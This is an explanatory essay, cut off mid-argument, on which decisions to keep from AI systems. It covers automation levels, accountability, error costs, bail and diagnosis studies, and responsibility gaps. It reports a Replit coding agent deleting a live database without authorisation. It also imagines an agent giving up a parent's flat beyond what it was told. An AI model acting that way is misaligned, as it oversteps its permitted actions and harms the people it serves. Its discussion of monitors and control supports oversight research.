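# Which decisions to keep from AI systems, and how to use AI help without unhealthy dependence

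## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a program's output settle a matter that a person or an institution would otherwise settle. AI systems now forecast illness, rank job applicants, write reports and answer questions in ordinary language. Most uses fall well short of delegation, as when a doctor looks at a program's estimate and then makes up her own mind. Many writers use "non-delegable" for decisions that a law, a rule or a personal resolution requires a human to make; a plainer term is "reserved decisions". A related worry is that people who keep a decision may still rely on AI to make it. In the worst case, this leads to dependence, a lasting state in which they cannot, or feel they cannot, do without AI.

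In an invented case, Mr Doyle is 84 and lives alone. His local council pays for fourteen hours of home care a week, and once a year a council officer decides whether he keeps them. The council has bought an AI system that processes the carers' visit notes and his doctor's letters, estimates how likely he is to fall or to go into hospital, and drafts the assessment, including a recommended number of hours. This year the recommendation is nine. His daughter Anne, who lives two hours away and has a spare room, doesn't know about the draft. She describes her father's situation to a chatbot and asks whether he should move in with her.

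### The steps of a decision

Deciding involves several steps, and in the officer's case there are at least seven. Someone sets the aim of home care, which could be to keep people out of hospital, to let them live as they wish or to stay within a budget. Someone gathers facts, such as how far Mr Doyle can walk, whether he eats and who visits. Someone predicts how he will fare on fourteen hours of care and on nine. Someone weighs his needs against other people's, because five hours of a carer's time may be worth more to another resident than to him. Someone then chooses the number of hours, and someone acts on that choice by changing the carers' rota and sending a letter. Finally, someone should review the result in a few months and correct it if he is not coping.

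A machine can take over any of these steps without the rest. The council could buy software that only types up the visit notes, or only forecasts falls. It could also automate the letter and the rota and leave all the thinking to the officer. A machine can even end up setting the aim, usually without anyone intending it. If the supplier built the system to predict hospital admissions, the draft assessment will be about admissions, and it will leave out Mr Doyle's loneliness because nobody asked for a forecast of it. Something similar can happen to Anne. She will choose and act herself, but if the chatbot's answer opens with his safety, she may never ask what he wants.

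Handing one early step of a decision to an AI system can settle the outcome. Dina Babushkina illustrates this with a thought experiment in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. You must decide whether to adopt an animal that you cannot see. If it is a dog, you will take it home to your family. Your only information comes from a "decision plug", her term for an AI system that takes in a photograph and gives a percentage for how likely the animal is to be a dog. Its advertised success rate is high. You don't know that every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, so the system goes by the background and may well classify a wolf on grass as a dog. You still make the choice, but the plug has supplied your only reason for it.

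Babushkina wants philosophers to focus more on decisions and less on actions. A decision doesn't change the world until the person acts on it, so before then she can still compare alternatives, ask whether the AI's output is a good reason to believe anything, and change her mind. The officer can do this from the moment the draft appears on her screen until the letter goes out.

### Levels of automation

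Engineers had a vocabulary for this long before chatbots. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale from no automation to complete automation. Sheridan's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they meant it to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale didn't tell designers how to use it, but the original paper had never set out to do so. The scale is still a good way to see how many intermediate levels there are between relying on the officer's judgement and relying on the machine's.

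| Level | What the computer does | In Mr Doyle's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The officer visits, assesses and decides alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Software shows every care package on offer |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Software shows three packages |
| 4 | Suggests one | The draft recommends nine hours |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | The officer clicks "approve"; software changes the rota and sends the letter |
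| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | Nine hours take effect on Friday unless the officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The hours change and the officer receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The officer learns of the change if she looks up the file |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for it | The officer hears only about cases the software flags |
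| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to anyone | The hours change and no officer has any part in it |

If the officer does nothing, Mr Doyle keeps his fourteen hours at every level up to 5, but loses five of them from level 6 on. Assistance ends and delegation begins between those two levels. In assistance, an AI system supplies facts, predictions, options or drafts, and a person makes the choice. In delegation, the system's output becomes the decision unless someone steps in. The software may be identical in both cases, even in the number it recommends, and the council could switch from assistance to delegation or back by changing a single setting.

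The common "loop" terms correspond to these levels. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it, as at level 5. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it, which fits level 6. Level 7 is borderline because the officer can restore Mr Doyle's hours but cannot undo a week he has already gone without them. Beyond level 7, she is out of the loop, and no one approves or watches his case. These labels describe who has the power to stop the change, but not how carefully anyone checks it.

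One number for a whole system hides the differences between its functions. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Sheridan published in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, splits the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and gives each its own level. The council's system, for example, collects the notes and computes the risk without asking anybody, but it only suggests a number of hours and sends nothing until the officer approves. A different council might want the opposite, with officers gathering the facts on a home visit and software applying a fixed formula to them. The model leaves out setting the aim and reviewing the result, which are easy to forget when a council buys software but also affect what happens to Mr Doyle.

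The scale also wrongly implies that any gain for the machine is a loss for the person. An officer whose software flags a contradiction between the doctor's letter and the visit notes has more automation than before, but probably also understands the case better.

AI agents are harder to place on the scale. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and acts through software, while a plain chatbot only answers. Anne's chatbot can tell her what people usually consider before a parent moves in. An agent with access to her email and her father's accounts, told to sort out the move, could write to the council, cancel his carers and give notice on his flat without Anne making any of those decisions individually.

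It is harder to say whether she has delegated them. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene discussed the problem in an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), using the example of a robot that walks on legs. Its operator does not decide where each foot lands, but has decided to leave that to the machine. Greene thought this was the right model in general, and that people may let machines decide things if they have chosen which things. But he also saw a limit. Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not break the law or spend all the company's money, because both take that for granted. With a machine that can act in open-ended ways, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Anne meant the agent to book a van, and did not think to tell it that giving up the flat was her father's decision.

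### Two early reasons for a limit

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, the ancestor of today's chatbots. Running a script called DOCTOR, it picked keywords out of a typed sentence and used them to reply like a psychotherapist. The program was very simple, as Weizenbaum acknowledged. He was startled by how quickly people still became emotionally involved with it, as David M. Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* (2023).

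Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum separated what computers cannot do from what they ought not to do. Computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, he wrote, and may even get some of them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought the limits on their use were ethical, so no advance in mathematics or engineering would locate them. Berry, who quotes the passage in *Judging Computation* (2024), suggests calling a task "uncomputable" in an ethical sense when a machine could do it but a society judges that it should not.

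Weizenbaum makes two arguments in the passage. The first is that a computer reaches its verdict "always and necessarily" on the wrong kind of basis. If that is true, no improvement in the machine will help. The second is that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". His word "now" allows that this could change. Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes his distinction as one between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement. It also attributes to him the view that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, which, at least on wisdom, is a stronger claim than his 1976 sentence makes.

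The permanent argument is bolder and easier to dispute. If the council's system kept more old people safely at home than its officers did, many residents would not much mind what it based its decisions on. To defend the argument, Weizenbaum would have to show that Mr Doyle is owed a certain kind of reason as well as a good result.

The other early statement is a single page, apparently from an internal IBM training course in 1979. It states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Its origin is poorly documented. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post. The person who posted it supplied the 1979 date and later reported that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times without finding a copy. IBM's own website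 still quotes the line and attributes it to a 1979 training manual.

The argument needs a premise that the page leaves out, which is that whoever makes a management decision must be someone others can hold accountable. If that premise is true, the conclusion follows however good the computer is, because even a program that never made a mistake would have no job to lose and no one to answer to.

The two reasons rule out different things. If the officer approves the nine hours, puts her name to them and answers for them at an appeal, she meets IBM's condition, even if the software did everything else. Weizenbaum's objection still applies, because the number came from a calculation. If engineers built a machine that was wise by any test anyone could devise, Weizenbaum's argument from wisdom would no longer apply, but IBM's would. The reasons also differ in Anne's case. The demand for accountability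 barely applies to her, because she is not a manager and no tribunal will review what she does with her spare room, but her question clearly calls for wisdom.

Weizenbaum recognized the other reason too. In 1972, in a passage that Berry quotes, he warned that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. Philosophers now call a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible a responsibility gap. Bonderud's more recent article on IBM's website, *AI decision-making*, is less strict than IBM's training page. Bonderud opens with the 1979 statement, asks whether it still holds, and answers that "there's no hard-and-fast line". A company might require staff to approve each step before the AI system acts, or might only have them check the results now and then, which is far apart from the first option on the scale of levels.

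### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

AI use is common in American workplaces, but heavy use is not. In the U.S. Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, about 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of eleven tasks. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu et al., 2026), based on a survey of 38,375 adults that summer, found that 45% of workers used it at least once a month. A study reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) found that 28% use it every week. The time savings are even more concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who save at least eight hours a week account for over half of all hours saved.

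Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer to the question of who decides. In July the research group surveyed 1,106 employed adults, and 20% said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to pass to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, which only 7.1% of respondents reported. Epoch AI calls this delegation, but the survey measured who does the work, not who makes the decisions. A manager who has AI summarise a report and then makes the decision herself has had help without handing over the decision. It may be more informative that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That could mean the outputs were good or that workers didn't check them carefully, and Epoch AI cautions that editing is not a direct measure of quality.

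Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 people who work with technology and found a sharp rise in the use of agents over a year (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). Most of their organisations still limited what an agent may do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for staff in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Many of the agents still stop to wait for a person, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that these waits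 account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. With this much agent work, nobody can approve every step with care, so someone has to choose which steps will wait for approval.

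## Stakes, reversibility and the power to take a decision back

One way to choose which steps should wait for a person is to ask how much harm a mistake by the machine would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether anyone would notice it, and whether a person would make fewer mistakes. If the council wrongly cuts Mr Doyle's care to nine hours, he may fall and break a hip on a morning when nobody comes, and giving him the hours back would not undo the injury.

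These questions fit into a short calculation, shown here with invented figures. Suppose the council's software gets the hours wrong in a = 2% of cases, an officer working alone gets them wrong in h = 5%, and a mistake costs L = £10,000 on average. An officer who reviews the software's draft catches d = 30% of its mistakes. Each review costs c = £20, and it costs k = £60 for her to decide a case herself from the start.

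| Who decides | Expected cost per case | If every mistake costs £10,000 | If each software mistake costs £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | aL | £200 | £1,200 |
| Software, with an officer's review | a(1 − d)L + c | £160 | £860 |
| Officer alone | hL + k | £560 | £560 |

When every mistake costs £10,000, software with review is cheapest, even though the officer misses most of the software's mistakes. Review saves money whenever it costs less than the mistakes it prevents would have (adL, here £60 per case).

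The formula assumes that the officer never changes a correct recommendation to a wrong one. If she did so in one in a hundred of the cases where the software was right, that would add £98 per case to the cost, and the council would do better to let the software decide without her. That could easily happen. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

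### Mistakes that repeat across many users

The last column of the table shows what could happen if every council in the country bought the same faulty software. Suppose that when a carer misses a visit, the software treats the visit as unneeded, so residents across the country lose hours of care. Each council sees a few odd cases, and nobody connects them for a year. By then many residents have been in hospital, and there are too few carers to restore everyone's hours at once. If each of the software's mistakes now costs £60,000, the officer working alone becomes the cheapest option, although she still makes more than twice as many mistakes. With these figures, she becomes cheaper than the unreviewed software once its mistakes cost more than £28,000 each, and cheaper than the reviewed software at about £38,600.

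Repetition alone doesn't raise the expected loss per case. If software makes unrelated mistakes in 2% of 100,000 cases, about 2,000 residents get the wrong hours. If it instead has a 2% chance of a fault that affects all 100,000, the expected number is also 2,000. The formula gives both the same expected loss per case if L is the same, but L is probably higher for the shared fault, because a care system can absorb 2,000 scattered mistakes much more easily than 100,000 at once.

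A simulated job market provides some evidence that AI systems from different companies share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) modelled a market in which each firm interviews a quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got no interview, and the share was higher still when every firm used the same model. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case good human recruiters would have turned them down too.

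The problem appears in a weaker form in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined models from pymetrics, which scores job applicants on how they play a set of games. Different companies shared 42 of the models, but few applicants were scored by the same one twice. Among applicants who made four applications, 10% failed every time. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so a bad result carries over to their applications to other employers during that time.

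Human prejudice is often less uniform than the bias of a shared AI model. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a large 2022 experiment in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, though the gap varied widely between employers. An applicant whom one firm rejects out of prejudice may still get a fair hearing at another, but not if the firms share a biased model.

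But a shared fault is easier to repair. Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that once someone finds a problem in an algorithm, they can often correct it in a way that might not be possible with people. The supplier could fix the missed-visit fault in every council overnight, whereas retraining thousands of officers could take years, so much depends on how soon someone finds the fault. A council could reduce L by comparing its results with other councils' each month, without moving any decisions back to officers.

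### When high stakes favour the machine

The main objection to keeping high-stakes decisions with people is that high stakes can be a reason to use software instead. Suppose a mistake costs £1 million whoever makes it, and the other figures stay as they were. The expected cost is then £14,020 for software with review and £50,060 for the officer. If the software makes fewer mistakes, its advantage grows with the harm a mistake can do. Anyone who wants a person to decide because the stakes are high has to show that the software makes more mistakes than people do, or worse ones.

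The best-known argument for letting an algorithm decide comes from bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or commit a crime if released before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain why bail suited a comparison between the algorithm and judges. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the algorithm predicted the same outcomes the judges had to assess. The courts also assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Kleinberg and colleagues could therefore use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

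The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people, but from all levels of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. In simulations, following the algorithm cut either crime (mostly failures to appear) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, and also reduced racial disparities. Even a model that only predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

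Later work has been less favourable to the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing the judges' decisions with the machine's where those mistakes occurred gave better results, but whether replacing all of them helped depended on how one weighed jailing against crime.

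*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In cases chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, and so would following a large language model. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, following it would have meant demanding cash bail from 195 people whom the judge released without bail, and releasing without bail 89 people from whom the judge demanded it.

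These results don't necessarily conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model, while the Wisconsin tool adds up points for a handful of factors, and the judges and defendants were different too. An error rate applies to a particular tool in a particular place, so a council can't take one from somebody else's study.

In medicine, recent comparisons mostly favour AI. Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 76 real emergency cases. At the first assessment, it reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of them, against 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The gap was widest when the least information was available. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians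 on complex cases.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems and eight Polish doctors on 150 invented primary-care patients. The systems and doctors had to question each patient before giving a diagnosis. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, and the AI systems' in 67% to 82%. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the top-scoring system, but the four general-purpose models from other companies also beat the doctors.

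In the same study, all five AI systems were wrong about eight of the 150 patients. If they had erred independently, their error rates imply that this would have happened with about 0.15 patients on average, so probably with none. For seven of the eight patients, every doctor who saw the case was wrong too, so hard cases explain much of the overlap. A second AI system is therefore a weaker check than its own accuracy suggests, and a second doctor may not help much with those patients either.

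A correct diagnosis is only part of good care. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports Brodeur's warning that a model might find the right diagnosis but also propose unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatments. The evidence is mixed, because every AI system in the Polish study also scored above the doctors on initial treatment, although one only barely. But an invented patient is easier to treat than a real one who has other illnesses and doesn't want surgery.

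The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argue in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that AI alone will probably do better at the thinking part of medicine than doctors alone or doctors with AI (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026). If they are right, a doctor who intervenes would make care worse. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* supports them. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

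John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies behind the paper were simulations, that some contradicted its conclusion, and that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot. Emanuel answered that the paper predicts the situation in four years. Whyte's objections are good reasons to run trials with real patients, and those trials may well support Emanuel. If they do, accuracy will be a reason to give those tasks to AI, and doctors who want to keep them will need a different argument.

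### Mistakes that nobody sees

The calculation so far assumes that a and h are known, but often nobody can observe them in full. When a judge jails a defendant, no one finds out whether he would have come to court if released. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The Minneapolis Fed's *who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that this may push decision-makers to be too harsh, because only their lenient mistakes are discovered.

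In home care, giving someone too many hours is a harder mistake to notice than giving too few. If the council cuts Mr Doyle's hours and he falls, somebody will probably ask why. But if it leaves him with fourteen hours when nine would have been enough, nobody will notice, and another resident will go without. Software that learned from the council's past mistakes would therefore learn mainly from cases where residents got too little care.

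Researchers can get around part of this problem. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not calculate how often the judge was wrong, because the outcome for anyone who had to post cash bail was partly unknowable. But the judge saw the tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases, and the recommendation could affect defendants only through the judge's decision. The researchers could therefore calculate how much the judge's error rate differed with and without the recommendation. The tool never decided a case on its own, so they could calculate only a range for how well it would have done.

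A council could copy this design by showing officers the draft in half its cases. The trial would cost little, and the council would learn more from it than from the supplier's accuracy figures. But the trial would still miss harms that nobody records, such as Mr Doyle's loneliness.

### What consequences can justify

Arguments from consequences usually support delaying the use of AI or using it only with checks. If nobody has measured the software's error rate on frail people who live alone, the council should wait. If the software does well on average but its rare mistakes are dreadful, an officer should approve every large cut. Both conclusions depend on figures that can change. A better model makes fewer mistakes, monthly audits catch faults sooner, and a four-week delay before any cut takes effect leaves time to correct a mistake before it does much harm.

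Caputo comes closer to "never", drawing on American administrative law. Under that law, Congress may delegate power to an expert agency only with a principle to guide it, and must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. By analogy, he suggests marking some areas of AI governance as non-delegable, such as the thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI. Yet he would let AI systems design the rules even in these areas if people gave them substantial instruction and oversight, which in practice means "only with checks".

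A permanent ban on AI making a decision is easiest to defend on these grounds when a single mistake would be catastrophic and the decision comes up too rarely for anyone to measure the AI's error rate. Nobody can measure the human error rate in such cases either. Not knowing either rate is a reason for delay, second opinions and a strong presumption against the irreversible act, but it doesn't show that a person should make the decision.

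### Reversing a decision and revoking the delegation

The council can give Mr Doyle back his fourteen hours, which reverses one decision. It can also switch off the software and return every assessment to its officers, which revokes the delegation. Having one of these powers does not guarantee the other. Anne can instantly shut down the agent arranging her father's move, but if the agent has already given up his flat, he may not get it back. The council may have the opposite problem, because it can correct any single case on appeal but after ten years may have no officers left who know how to assess anyone.

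Checking decisions one at a time won't catch this second kind of loss, because each assessment may be minor and easy to correct. The expected-cost calculation can even hide it. Suppose the officers' error rate rises from 5% to 12% because they no longer practise, and bringing them back costs £300 per case instead of £60. The human option now costs £1,500, more than the faulty software's £1,200. The council would therefore keep the software, although it would have gone back to the officers at their original error rate and cost.

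Emanuel and Khosla's prediction raises the same difficulty. According to IT之家, they expect the gap between AI and doctors to widen, partly because doctors who rely on AI will lose skills. If they are right, delegating to AI will itself produce some of the evidence for delegating. A comparison of AI and doctors may still be accurate when it is made, and a patient at that time should want whichever is better. But a health service deciding now whether to delegate should count the loss of doctors' skills as a drawback, because those skills are the alternative to AI.

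*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes the ability to drop a goal and choose another. The paper argues that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and that the AI involved need not be especially advanced. It also distinguishes levels of goals. A council that no longer decides individual home care hours has lost control at a low level, but it keeps control at a higher level if it can still change what home care is for and get a different service as a result.

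### Who sets the aims

Li and colleagues argue that this higher level must stay with people. They use "anchor" for any point where trusted outside information, or a standard people have authorised, enters an autonomous system. Their argument starts with what a machine can know about its own conduct. A made-up entry in a bibliography can look exactly like a real one, so a checker can't tell them apart by reading the paper alone and has to search the literature.

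The same reasoning applies to checking whether a system still serves its goal. Suppose the council wants residents to live as they wish, and a carer's notes on Mr Doyle read "ate lunch, no complaints". The notes would be the same whether he was content or had given up complaining. A monitor that uses only the notes must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A second monitor that uses the same notes doesn't help. Somebody has to get information from outside the notes, most obviously by asking him.

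Li and colleagues show that no algorithm can examine every possible system in advance and correctly report whether it will keep its goal forever. They consider a system that runs another program and changes its goal if that program ever stops. To predict whether the goal will change, an algorithm would have to predict whether the other program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Checks therefore have to happen while the system runs.

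Li and colleagues use a simple model to space these checks. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being correct, given that the earlier steps were, then 13 steps in a row have at least a 51% chance of all being correct. At 14 steps that minimum falls to 49%, so a designer who wants at least an even chance of a faultless run between checks should check every 13 steps. At 99% per step the interval grows to 68 steps, though a designer who wants a 90% chance of a faultless run would need to check every 10. Irreversible actions need their own check wherever they occur. Their example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on changes.

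Machines can do much of this checking, and Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers to show where. Software can verify a mathematical proof with almost no human attention while it runs. Content moderation needs regular audits of a sample, and long tasks by AI agents need checks along the way. People keep two kinds of task: setting goals, such as those of a public policy, and giving final approval where the rules require an accountable person. A single job can fall into several tiers, so Mr Doyle's review might combine automatic arithmetic, audited predictions and an aim that councillors choose.

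The mathematics supports less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that some information must come from outside the system's record, but a person need not supply it. A program can search a library catalogue, and a sensor can report that Mr Doyle hasn't left his bedroom. Li and colleagues accept this, and say that data, sensors and automated procedures can all convey a standard that people have set.

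Li and colleagues base their case for human authority on the separate premise that the AI systems they are discussing serve human purposes. A system that replaced those purposes with its own, without authorisation, would no longer be that kind of system. This is true, but almost by definition, and it doesn't explain why a wiser machine should not choose the aims. Their framework also leaves open whether the people in charge have chosen a legitimate standard, so a council whose only aim was to save money could satisfy it completely.

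A better argument is that an error rate depends on an aim, because nobody can count mistakes until someone has said what counts as one. Software that predicts hospital admissions perfectly has an error rate of zero if the aim is to prevent admissions, but may do badly if the aim is to let people live as they wish. Its accuracy on the first aim isn't evidence that it has a right to choose between them. It might still give excellent advice on that choice, perhaps better than the councillors' own ideas. Some choices between aims may have no single correct answer.

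The power to revise its aims also lets the council correct a bad one, though residents suffer until it does. If the council has permanently given that power away, every later decision may repeat the mistake, however accurately the software works. The strongest absolute rule that an argument from consequences can support is that nobody should delegate the setting of aims irreversibly. Under that rule, a council could still let software adjust the aims from month to month, as long as councillors could see the changes and overrule them.

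People sometimes limit their own future choices on purpose. A government may give a central bank independence because it doesn't trust itself to set interest rates before an election. But a legislature can usually change the bank's mandate with a new law, so the commitment slows revision without preventing it. Someone who wanted to delegate a decision irrevocably to an AI system would have to be confident that the system will stay reliable and that no one will ever have good reason to want something else from it.

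Keeping this power takes more than formal authority. Chin and colleagues hold that control also requires ways to sense what is happening and to act on it. Councillors might have the legal right to change the aim of home care but learn about that care only from the software's own reports. They would have no independent way to notice that residents like Mr Doyle were miserable, even though they were safe and well fed.

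## Responsibility, value judgements and respect for the person judged

Suppose trials show that the council's software assesses home care better than its officers do. Suppose also that councillors can still change its aims, and that someone visits residents to see how they are. Even then, some philosophers would want a person to decide how much care Mr Doyle gets. One argument is that somebody must be able to answer for the decision. Another is that machines should not make value judgements. A third is that Mr Doyle deserves a decision from someone who understands what losing five hours of care would mean to him.

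### Someone has to answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility has three premises:

1. If a decision may seriously harm someone, there must be a person who can fairly answer for it.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they had enough control over.
3. When a machine that learns makes the decision, no person has enough control over it, and the machine can't answer for itself.

If all three are true, people should not leave such decisions to machines that learn.

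Premises 2 and 3 come from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows how a candle normally behaves, which gives the user control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory is different, because neither its maker nor its owner can predict what it will do.

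Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, since the system had changed its own settings by then and has to make some errors in order to learn. Another example is a program that checks samples for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care over false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. A specialist could check every result and take responsibility for it, but then the clinic wouldn't need the program.

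In such cases there is a responsibility gap. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, so he did not propose banning them. He concluded that law and moral practice needed a way to deal with the gap.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow defends a version of premise 1 for autonomous weapons. He argues that an army owes it even to its enemies that someone can take responsibility for their deaths, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and the reasons for the killing.

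Matthias describes a case that counts against premise 1. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, so society bears the loss, as it does with many accidents through taxes and insurance. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. The same reply works for home care, because a council that buys assessment software knows beforehand that some residents will get the wrong hours, so it can't call each mistake an accident.

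Premise 1 also conflates several demands. If Mr Doyle falls after a mistaken cut to his hours, Anne may want compensation, an explanation, the hours restored and someone to blame. The council can pay her father, explain what went wrong and restore his hours even if no employee is to blame.

For this reason premise 2 is less convincing for organisations than for individuals. The law often makes an employer pay for harm that a careless employee caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It could likewise make the council or the supplier pay for the software's mistakes, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias now thinks that society can't close the gap without taking on the big technology firms and rich people who can afford to break the rules. Liability won't help Mr Doyle much if the supplier can outspend him in court. It also leaves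 Anne with nobody to blame, but that may be the right result if nobody behaved badly. Blaming an officer who had no real control over the software would be another injustice.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard challenges premise 3 more directly by denying that learning machines create a gap at all. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology, including the machines themselves. This is plausible for some parts of the practice, since people can correct or retire a harmful machine much as they retrain or dismiss an employee. But retrained software still can't give Anne the kind of answer she wants, because it would lose nothing by apologizing.

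The missing control is easier to find among the people around the machine. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a military chain of command already divides responsibility between decision-makers at different levels and limits what each may do alone. If an autonomous weapon operated within that chain, its creators and the military and civilian leaders above it would still be responsible. A council has a hierarchy too. Its director of care chose the software, decided which cases it may settle and can switch it off.

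Matthias would object that the director still can't predict what the software will do to Mr Doyle. He thinks statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out a mistake by any one of them. But the director is deciding for all the residents together. If she adopts software that gets 2% of cases wrong, she has accepted about 2,000 wrong assessments in every 100,000, and she can explain that officers would have made 5,000. She had full control over that choice, so she can answer for it, including to the residents it harmed.

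### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that meaningful human control at this distance must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a neighbour who cooks for Mr Doyle moves away. This is a reason to give him more care, so software that would still recommend nine hours fails the condition, even if an officer supervises it constantly. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. An officer who approves drafts without understanding the software does not meet this condition, but the director or an engineer might.

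A fully automatic system could meet both conditions, and involving an officer doesn't guarantee that either is met. The argument from responsibility therefore doesn't require a person to decide Mr Doyle's hours, but it does rule out delegating the decision to software when nobody understands the software well enough to answer for using it.

### Machines that evaluate

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that asking who supervises a machine skips an earlier question, which is what kind of output people should want from it. His argument has three premises:

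1. Some outputs describe things, and others evaluate them.
2. When a machine evaluates, (a) nobody can measure how well it does so, (b) it lacks the moral agency that evaluating takes, (c) it may change people's values, and (d) it can't give the considerations that would justify its verdict.
3. These are good enough reasons to leave evaluating to people.

He concludes that machines should only describe.

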